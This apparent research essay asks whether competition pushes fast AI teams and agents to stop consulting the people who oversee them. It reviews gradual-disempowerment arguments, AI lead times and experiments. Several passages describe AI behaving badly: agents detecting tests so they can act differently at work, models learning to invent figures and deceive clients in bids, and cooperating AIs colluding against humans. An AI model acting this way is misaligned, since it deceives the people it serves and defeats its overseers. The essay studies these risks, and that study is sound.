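He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its designers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and developers discovered some of their abilities only after release. This shows developers accepting less transparency for better performance. But nobody had a transparent program that could write essays, so developers weren't choosing between two systems that could both do the job, whereas a firm deciding whether to keep its human reviewers is.

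Hendrycks and Shulman seem to disagree about deletion. Shulman expects successful ems to accept it, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that are hard to switch off, perhaps because a business has come to rely on them. Both could be right, since Shulman is discussing individual copies, while Hendrycks's point also applies to a whole model. Customers may like a model because they can start and stop copies of it thousands of times a day, and still find the model itself very hard to replace. If they can't do without it, they also lose much of their power to insist that it consult them.

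### Breeding or running wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. In their view, evolution is most Darwinian when small, undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from competitors, redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for wanted traits such as docility. They also draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce the traits that blind selection tends to.

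They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that makes a similar distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction, while in the "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. Müller and his colleagues warn that AI capable of evolving might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks we are further from that than they suggest.

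Two points in Hendrycks's paper count against relying on breeding. First, breeders compete with each other, so a company that breeds for caution may lose to one that doesn't. Second, breeders can select only for what they can observe. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so the cars could pass without running cleanly in normal use. An agent that could recognize a test might likewise ask for permission during tests but not at work.

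Even successfully breeding agents for obedience wouldn't guarantee that they consult people before acting. An obedient agent asks when its owner wants it to, and an owner who is losing business to faster rivals may tell it to stop asking. Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the fear that agents will seize power for themselves, but less of one to the fears that owners will stop wanting to be asked or that nobody will ask the other people affected.

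### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this second fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their future even if each AI system did what its users asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people.

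If AI did the work, institutions would no longer need people in this way. People would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, since strikers would have no leverage and consumers would have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can't compete at all. Governments would face similar pressure from rival countries.

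*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams might win on efficiency while producing work that reflects human values less well. A person would be involved in every decision at such a firm but might no longer be directing those decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that institutions neglect people they don't need by pointing to states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes, which can make them less responsive to citizens. The parallel is reasonable but incomplete, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that already answer to the public may therefore continue to do so after they stop needing it. Kulveit and colleagues also give no figure for the disadvantage of strict oversight, so their argument establishes the direction of the pressure but not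 the size of *d*.

### Ownership, law and AI delegates

One objection is that people would own the AI systems and so collect the profits. In August 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised this with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small income forever.

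The aristocrats are an imperfect parallel because they mostly didn't own the factories, whereas human shareholders would own the AI companies. Duvenaud's other example, monarchy, fits better because kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Shareholders could similarly keep their dividends while agents and managers made the decisions without asking them.

Another objection is that customers and the law can reward agents that defer to people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) quotes the critic Green, who thinks that people can't perform the oversight such policies expect and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green would shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions.

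Kulveit and colleagues support rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a further feedback loop. Institutions that treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck remove it, people lose the skills they no longer use, and handing over more decisions then seems even more sensible. This argument is theoretical and concerns a future society, so it shows how the loop could work but not how strong it would be.

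The law is more promising than these replies suggest, because a rule that binds every firm selling in a large market puts none of them at a disadvantage there. The remaining pressure comes from other countries, and whatever the law requires, some buyers will pay for an agent that asks.

A third possibility is to give people AI representatives that can keep up with other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates. Hendrycks describes a related idea, a "moral parliament" in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories and follows the outcome of their negotiations and votes. Either approach could remove most of the delay.

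Duvenaud doubts that a faithful personal AI is enough, because competition would still drive everyone towards choices they dislike. My AI delegate might correctly advise me to drop oversight of my firm because you have dropped oversight of yours, and your delegate might give you the same advice. Hendrycks makes a similar point with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can divide sharply even though every resident wants some diversity. But delegates could negotiate at AI speed, so they might agree on a common rule before either firm gained much from dropping oversight, though they would still need somebody to enforce it. Hendrycks suggests cooperating AIs could band together against those that break the rules, but he warns that they might also collude against humans.

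### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* depict society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form coalitions and fight over it, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. He borrows an image from Roland, who wrote a history of war and technology, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

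Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue it could backfire. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them instead, the state gains power over people who no longer pay for it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in control, then fail to deliver because of competition. These arguments explain why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would, and Jedlička is right that organised opposition could change the incentives.

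The pace of growth also affects how much time people have to intervene. In an economy that doubles every month, a growth penalty of 0.1 would halve the odds of firms that consult in about the time a legislature might take to pass one law. At something like today's pace of growth, the same decline would take long enough for several generations of voters to have the chance to stop it.

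## What changes when a fast team has no rival

Consulting its principals puts a fast team at a competitive disadvantage only if a rival could overtake it. Without such a rival, the team can wait a day for every answer and still finish first. Five arrangements might put a team in this position.

| Arrangement | Why nobody overtakes the team | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| A long lead | Rivals start too far behind | The passing of time, or a leak |
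| A legal monopoly | A government licenses only one team | A rival abroad, or a new government |
| A verified treaty | Every team has to wait as long | Cheating that inspectors miss |
| Control of the hardware | Rivals can't get enough machines to run fast minds | New chip factories, or smuggling |
| A singleton | One power forbids rivals everywhere | The collapse of that power |

Of these ways to have no rival, only a lead runs out by itself. If Hanson is right that faster minds need proportionally more hardware, whoever controls the supply of chips could keep other people's minds slow. Partial control has not stopped competition so far. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American AI laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Chinese models still follow American ones within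 months.

### Four years or four thousand

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Everyone in such a race is tempted to give up safety for speed. But one player may be well ahead, as the United States was when it had the atomic bomb four years before the next country. If the leader reaches emulation first and has enough hardware to run its researchers as emulations at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead gives them 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures.

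The multiplication is right, but it applies only to thinking time. To a mind at that speed, computers seem a thousand times slower. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because the researchers could more easily keep track of the AI programs in their experiments. In the abstract of another talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she expects that having so much thinking per unit of computing power would favour deep theory over brute force. That helps if theory can solve the problem. A safety method that needs trials on a large AI system would still get only four years of trials, however long the researchers had to think about the results.

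Thinking faster doesn't let the team fit more consultation into its lead. A lead of four clock years has room for 1,461 one-day waits, or 104 votes that take two weeks each. If the team used half its lead for such votes, it could hold 52.

### Turning a lead into a consultation budget

Let *T* be the lead, measured as the clock time until a rival could catch up, and let *W* be the subjective work the team needs to do. The work takes *W*/*s* of clock time. Whatever remains is available for waiting, so the number of consultations the team can afford is

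*N* = (*T* − *W*/*s*) / *L*.

If a team has a six-month lead and a job that needs 50 subjective years, then at *s* = 1,000 the job takes 18 days of clock time and leaves about 164 days. That is enough time for 164 one-day consultations or 11 two-week ones. Eleven votes spread evenly over the work would come four and a half subjective years apart, about as often as a modern democracy holds a general election.

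Greater speed gives the team much more time for consultation at first, but further increases add little. At *s* = 100, the work takes the whole six months and leaves no time for questions. At 1,000, the team has time for 164 one-day consultations, and at 10,000 it has time for only 180.

Following the principals' advice takes much less time than waiting for it. If every answer forced the team to redo a subjective month of work, the rework would add about 44 minutes to a one-day wait. A fast team with a lead therefore has little reason to resent being overruled if the answer comes promptly. The principals can also answer twenty questions in one round of consultation, which adds only one to *N*.

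A team that spends its whole budget finishes just as its rival catches up, so it would be wise to keep some of the lead in reserve. It also has to guess *T*, the length of the lead. If the lead could be anywhere from two to ten months, planning on six risks losing the race, while planning on two leaves time for 42 one-day consultations instead of 164.

### How short leads are now

AI developers are the closest existing parallel to these teams, and they don't stay ahead of each other for long. Epoch AI tracks which model leads an index of capability that combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models then took the lead between GPT-4's run and June 2026, and half of them kept it for about seven weeks or less. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the seventeen, at 98 days.

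These figures exaggerate how quickly companies overtake one another. Epoch AI counts any improvement as a change at the top, even if it is smaller than the margin of error or comes from the company already in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days in a row.

The gaps between groups of developers are longer. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months under a stricter test of what counts as catching up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

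Here is what such leads would buy a team at *s* = 1,000 with 50 subjective years of work to do:

| Lead | One-day consultations | Two-week consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top) | 30 | 2 |
| Four months (closed models over open ones) | 103 | 7 |
| Seven months (American models over Chinese ones) | 194 | 13 |
| Four years (Salamon's example) | 1,442 | 103 |

Even the seven-week lead would be long enough for a lot of conversation with a small group of principals who answered within a day, but none of the current leads would allow much conversation with a whole electorate.

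All of these measurements start from the release date, but companies keep models to themselves before releasing them, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. However, the top-ranked company was still changing in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

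The people running these companies describe their leads similarly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports the essay, adds that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is most of the median lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

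Amodei also wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Because the law would bind every American company, the waits would reduce only their lead over foreign companies. A six-month lead would cover just two or three waits.

### Leads that leak, and leads that nobody spends

A follower can learn from a leader without repeating all its work. It can train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation), buy last year's training data at a fraction of the price, or steal from the leader. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that.

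A follower that relies on leaks also has less to copy when the leader stops producing anything new, so it slows down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as one reason for America to slow its own companies before it has an agreement with China. If a follower moves a third more slowly while the leader waits, a six-month lead lasts nine months, and the budget in the example grows from 164 one-day consultations to about 255. This gives no protection against a near-equal rival that does its own research, and the leading American companies are such rivals to one another.

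Theft would do more damage to a team of emulations than it does to AI companies today. A thief who copied the team's saved states would get the researchers themselves, with everything they had learned over subjective centuries, so the team would lose its lead overnight.

A team can consult five trustees in private, but asking fifty million voters would also tell its rivals what it is working on. If each public vote gave away enough to shorten the lead by a week, a two-week vote would use up three weeks of the lead, and the team would have time for seven votes instead of 11. Principals who want the public to decide would therefore have to choose between holding many votes and explaining each question fully.

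Nobody can be sure how long a lead is, either. Salamon's own example illustrates this. Soviet spies had worked inside the American bomb project, and the Soviet test of 1949 came sooner than American intelligence expected.

Uncertainty also makes people reluctant to use any of their lead to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian suspects that anxiety about China, more than any measurement, determines how large a lead people want, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, took a lead of six to nine months to mean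 that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

Qian's worry is plausible but may be too general. In his November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't. If he is right, some leaders do give up part of their lead, but the consultation budget is an upper limit, and a real team might use far less of it.

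### Selection inside a single team

A fast team with no rival still faces selection, because somebody has to decide which copies to keep running, and each decision favours some traits over others.

This internal selection could be much faster than selection between firms. Competing firms grow by adding hardware, which takes clock time, so thinking faster barely speeds up competition between them. But a manager can replace one copy with another on the same hardware as often as the team's speed allows.

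Suppose a manager reviews the copies every subjective month, and copies that consult the principals get, on average, 1% fewer places in the next month's team than copies that don't. If 99 in every 100 copies consult at the start, they fall to half the team after about 457 reviews, which take 38 subjective years, or two weeks of clock time at *s* = 1,000. A team with a six-month lead and no rival could therefore lose its habit of consulting before the principals held their first vote.

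Whether this happens depends on how the manager measures output. A copy that pauses for an answer looks unproductive if the manager counts work per clock hour, but not if the manager counts work per hour of running time. The principals could use one of their consultations to settle this rule, which would do more good than most of the questions the team might send them. Starting every copy from the same saved state would also help, since a manager can't select among identical copies, though somebody would still have to choose that state.

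Shulman describes changes to an emulation that raise its output but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values, and he thinks cut-throat competition could force everyone to adopt them. A team that nobody can overtake is free to refuse them. It can keep a slightly slower copy because that copy asks good questions. Selection within such a team follows the manager's preferences, so the outcome can only be as good as those preferences.

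### Losing the outside check

The competition that penalizes teams for stopping to consult their principals also gives those principals some protection. If two teams give conflicting accounts of the same problem, the principals know that at least one is wrong. If a team stops listening, they can hire the other one. A team with a monopoly can wait for its principals without falling behind a rival, but it also risks little by ignoring them.

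As a substitute for this check, Amodei proposes that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so they can confirm that it is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Human evaluators can do this work at today's companies. But if the team ran at *s* = 1,000, an evaluator who went home for a 60-hour weekend would return to find that almost seven subjective years had passed for the team.

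The evaluators would therefore have to be emulations too. Salamon's abstract suggests something similar for a later stage, when many fast copies of emulations would monitor less humanlike AI systems. Like a standing panel of proxies, the evaluators would drift, so the principals would need to replace them regularly with fresh copies.

The principals could also divide the team in two and have each half check the other's work, bringing only their disagreements to the humans. The halves should be copies of different people, because copies of one person will tend to miss the same things. The team would need more hardware but would lose little of its lead. But the two halves would have far more contact with each other than with anyone outside, and might settle their differences privately.

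Legal monopolies, treaties and singletons all raise the problem of how to align whoever enforces them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, raised this problem with Amodei's proposed speed limit. In his view, Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. That would make those companies secure enough to consult the public, but it would also leave the public with fewer ways to make them do so.

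## Experiments on cut-off crews and competing AI models

No emulations exist to experiment on, but researchers have run related experiments on people and AI models. Some have sealed volunteers in mock spacecraft for months, with slow and limited contact with the people directing them. Others have made AI models compete, kept the winners and looked at what changed. The crews are real people who answer to someone far away, but they don't go through selection, since nobody copies the members who cope best. The AI models do, but they are selected for how well they sell, bid or do arithmetic.

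### Six men and 520 days

In June 2010, six men entered a sealed facility in Moscow for a 520-day simulated flight to Mars and back. They were healthy volunteers aged 27 to 38, with backgrounds like those of astronauts. From day 54 to day 470, their messages to and from mission control were delayed, as they would be on a real voyage. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, tracked the men's sleep with wrist sensors, tested their reactions every week, and asked them about mood, stress and quarrels.

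The crew coped well on average, but their experiences differed widely. Their mean depression score was 2.2 out of 100, and nobody left early. One man reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though mostly mild ones. Another slept worse and worse, and accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on the reaction test. A third drifted onto a day of about 25 hours, and a fourth took to napping during the day, so for a fifth of the mission one of these two was asleep while everybody else was awake, or awake while everybody else was asleep. The other two showed no disturbance and reported no distress.

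These differences were fairly stable. On average, lasting differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers, and their reactions mostly appeared early and persisted. That supports two premises of the argument about ems, that people differ in how well they bear isolation and that a copy would inherit the difference. Basner and colleagues think much shorter tests might identify vulnerable people. An em's owner wouldn't need a shorter test, since a copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through 520 days in about twelve and a half hours.

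Two men out of six is very little evidence about how common such resilience is. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, but space agencies had chosen them. Rarity might not matter much to employers, since they would be choosing only about a thousand clans out of eight billion people.

The men may also have hidden their troubles. Before the mission, each man took a test of how much he tried to present himself in a flattering light. The man who reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. He may have been the unhappiest of the six, or he may only have been more frank than the others. The sleep records and reaction tests are harder to fake, and they also show large differences.

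After the mission, Basner and colleagues asked each man which two crewmates he had talked to most, and the two men who had coped best were named most often. This fits Hanson's expectation that productive ems will be well connected socially. It also means we can learn from the experiment about a small team cut off from everybody else, which is the most likely situation for a fast team, but almost nothing about a mind working alone.

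Preparation seems to matter as well as temperament. In an earlier Moscow study, where the crews hadn't trained together, one member left on day 63, probably because of a quarrel at a New Year's party. In the 105-day pilot for Mars-500, the volunteers' stress and sleep hardly changed, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. An employer who can make isolation bearable by training a team together has less reason to look for people who don't mind it.

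### Crews that ask less

The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with each other. The two most stressed men made 85% of these reports. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more autonomy might reduce the friction, though it would also give mission control less say.

*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova et al., 2021) reports that the Mars-500 crew became more autonomous over time, making more decisions themselves and telling mission control less about their needs and problems. They had learned that they could solve problems without harming the mission. Sometimes mission control then knew too little about the situation on board to give useful advice. Neither side could quickly confirm what the other thought, so both began to act on assumptions and grew more dissatisfied.

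Supolkina and colleagues looked for the same pattern in SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated trip to the Moon in the same chambers, with three women and three men. The crew could phone mission control during the first ten days and the last ten. In between, messages took five minutes each way.

| | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 320 | 34 |
| Total time on the phone | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
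| Average call | 2.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crew made about a tenth as many calls at the end, and the calls were about as long as before. During the months of delay, their video messages also fell from 200 in the first week to 115 to 120 a week near the end, and they mentioned problems and requests less often.

The innocent explanation is that an experienced crew has fewer questions about equipment and procedures than a new one. In the terms used earlier for fast teams, the crew could work longer between questions because it had become more reliable, which is what principals should want. The worrying explanation is that the crew stopped mentioning its problems, and so withheld what its principals needed to know, even if it solved every problem correctly. Supolkina and colleagues think both may be happening, but the experiment can't separate them because it had no similar crew with instant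 contact throughout.

In the last ten days, quick contact alone didn't bring the questions back. A fast team that stopped asking while answers were slow might not start again when they became faster. This is a weak test, though, because there was little left to decide at the end of the mission.

The crews still made contact during unusual events. In both Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19, communication rose during the simulated landing and then fell again. Real operations have a similar division between routine and surprise. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* analyses about half a year of voice traffic about Columbus, a laboratory on the International Space Station. Astronauts had to talk to the ground during 36% of the procedures examined. Better procedures and equipment could remove nearly all of these conversations, but unplanned situations still required talking to the ground live. A fast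 team's mandate would probably also let it handle routine decisions alone and refer surprises to its principals, who would be slowest to help when the team most needed them.

In SIRIUS-19, crew members with low anxiety scores made requests, criticised mission control and proposed ideas. Those with medium scores did none of these but passed on more information. If calm people both bear isolation better and speak up more, an employer who selected for calm would also get workers who consult somewhat more. The evidence for this is weak. SIRIUS-19 had only six crew members, and in Mars-500 the two men who argued most with mission control were the most stressed.

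These missions are a mild version of a fast team's situation. The crews waited at least ten minutes for a reply, while a team at *s* = 1,000 whose principals take an hour to answer experiences a wait 6,000 times that long. The crews also had no rivals and nothing to gain by acting without permission, and they knew when their mission would end. *When people start getting real* describes a later SIRIUS mission that lasted 240 days, but larger samples mostly come from shorter missions. Of the 64 crew members in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, 52 were confined for only 45 days, in a NASA habitat.

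### Training models to win an audience

Experiments on AI models can include the competition that the crews never faced. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates, or social media posts about real news. Another AI model played twenty members of the public, each with a short biography, and chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that the majority preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

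The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts in the article. El and Zou used a third AI model to count how often the texts misbehaved before and after training. These are the percentages for the second method:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
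| Populist language in speeches | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Each trained model also won between 50.5% and 57.5% of its head-to-head contests against its untrained version.

Training therefore weakened the effect of the instruction to be faithful, but in most rows the great majority of texts stayed faithful both before and after. El and Zou mostly describe relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute changes. The biggest is a 188.6% rise in invented figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. That change is real by their measure, since three separate counts gave nearly the same result. The 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation is about three more pitches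 out of 1,024, and the count for the untrained model varied by more than that when El and Zou repeated it.

The paper's abstract also misleadingly pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two Llama models trained by different methods. The model trained by the first method won 56.3% of its contests, which is 6.3 points above half but isn't the same as selling 6.3% more, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14% rise came from the model trained by the second method. The figures for elections have a similar problem.

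El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. The rate of invented figures in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So competition for an audience seems to shift behaviour, but which behaviours shift depends a lot on the audience.

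The models' gains also held with human volunteers, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices. El and Zou treated these choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest.

When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through OpenAI's own service, the service rejected the job. This restriction held because it was set outside the competition, so training the model to win could not weaken it. That is some reason to put a requirement to consult in law or in a team's access controls as well as in its instructions.

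### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Moloch's Bargain* changed the models' weights. Agents can also adapt by rewriting their own written instructions. This is cheaper, and any customer could set it up. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six leading models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by another AI model, chose between two bidders after reading only their claims. The bidding agent then reviewed the contest and revised its instructions.

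For all six models, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood from the start, even when nobody had mentioned deception. After a revision, every model won more contracts and told falsehoods in a larger share of its turns. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, while the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions in favour of honesty. The share of turns containing a falsehood settled around 40%, compared with up to 82% for agents revising freely. But two of the models, Gemini and Kimi, made more false claims in total, about 5.3 or 5.4 per session compared with about 3.7. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, which is odd because they define the number as a count of deceptive claims. The instruction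 to be honest seems to have concentrated the lies in fewer turns.

Agents could still win after honest coaching, as Gemini did on every contract. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contracts with instructions it had revised for honesty and 100% with instructions it had revised for deception, while agents that had made no revisions won between 11% and 22%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of agents competed over generations. The clients also never found out whether the winner could do the job. Real customers would, and Hanson's clans would have reputations to protect among people who talk to one another. The experiment shows what happens when lying has no penalty, and is much less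 informative about markets with repeat customers.

### A population under repeated selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the selection argument. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with a slightly reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but an agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). As a control, the researchers ran populations in which two agents chosen at random disappeared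 each round.

| | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though no agent was rewarded for wrong answers. An agent that writes less also reasons less, so selection for short answers removed the careful agents. Surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory" and "You exist only to compute and submit". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

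The agents knew nothing about the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have been scheming. This is a small example of what Hendrycks had argued in theory, that selection could produce agents that look selfish without having selfish intentions. It also suggests how consultation could disappear without anybody wanting it to. Stopping to ask takes time, just as arithmetic takes tokens. Customers who pay for speed and don't check results could therefore select against asking, as Pilgrim and colleagues' second market selected against arithmetic.

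Accuracy also rose to 67% in the control, under random removal. Rewording the instructions may have made them more thorough by itself, although the rise could also be chance. The accuracy market still ended significantly above the control, so selection caused part of its rise. The collapse in the token market is more convincing because it went against the upward drift in the control.

Selection in these markets was harsh. At the start, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the first market and 209 in the second, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. A 5% or 10% growth penalty would work far more slowly, leaving people much more time to notice and respond. The experiment also used one model and one kind of sum, and its agents passed on only their instructions.

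The result of selection can also depend on the underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a giving game for ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control run without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote their strategies.

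### When agents stop to ask

Whether selection can act on consultation depends on whether agents differ in how much they ask, and they do. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents software and database tasks with obstacles that a person could clear up, together with a tool for asking. The average number of questions per task varied widely between models:

| Model | Database tasks | Software tasks |
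|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Asking more questions didn't guarantee good work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 24% of the tasks even with the tool, on a measure covering three attempts. About 40% of its questions addressed a real obstacle, and it asked about roughly half of the obstacles. Newer models may do better, but a customer choosing among these models would learn little from the number of questions alone.

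An agent also has to know which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers, in which the request left out some facts. Some of the missing facts would change the best plan, while others had similar wording but made no difference. Agents uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly selective.

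This is a problem for a fast team that hopes to shorten its wait by asking only about its important decisions. If a team faced 100 open questions, ten of which mattered, and performed at the top of both ranges, it would ask 42 questions, about 37 of them unnecessary, and still miss about half of the ten. Liu and colleagues' research system got its best results when humans stepped in at six key decisions, but people had picked those decisions in advance.

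This work has less evidence on the time and effort that asking a person takes. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which compares autonomous agents with agents that work alongside a person, counts conversation turns, tool calls, human steps and tokens. None of these measures time spent waiting for a reply, which would be the main burden for a fast team. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer. From four suppliers, an agent must choose the cheapest that can deliver by a deadline it hasn't been told. It can search documents for the deadline, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In some versions the person is available only a quarter of the time.

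None of these experiments selects agents for how readily they ask questions. An experiment could do this by giving agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' first market a tool for asking a person questions and charging them for the wait. If the person always answered correctly, an agent would gain from asking whenever the charge was smaller than its expected fine for answering alone. That expected fine is 315 units per problem for an agent that is right 37% of the time, but only 30 for one that is right 94% of the time. The less accurate agent would therefore gain from asking at almost any reasonable charge.

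More capable agents would therefore stop asking at much lower prices, unless the fine for their remaining mistakes rose as they improved. The second market doesn't fine mistakes, so any charge for waiting would select against asking from the first round.

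## How consultative firms and democracies have fared in competition

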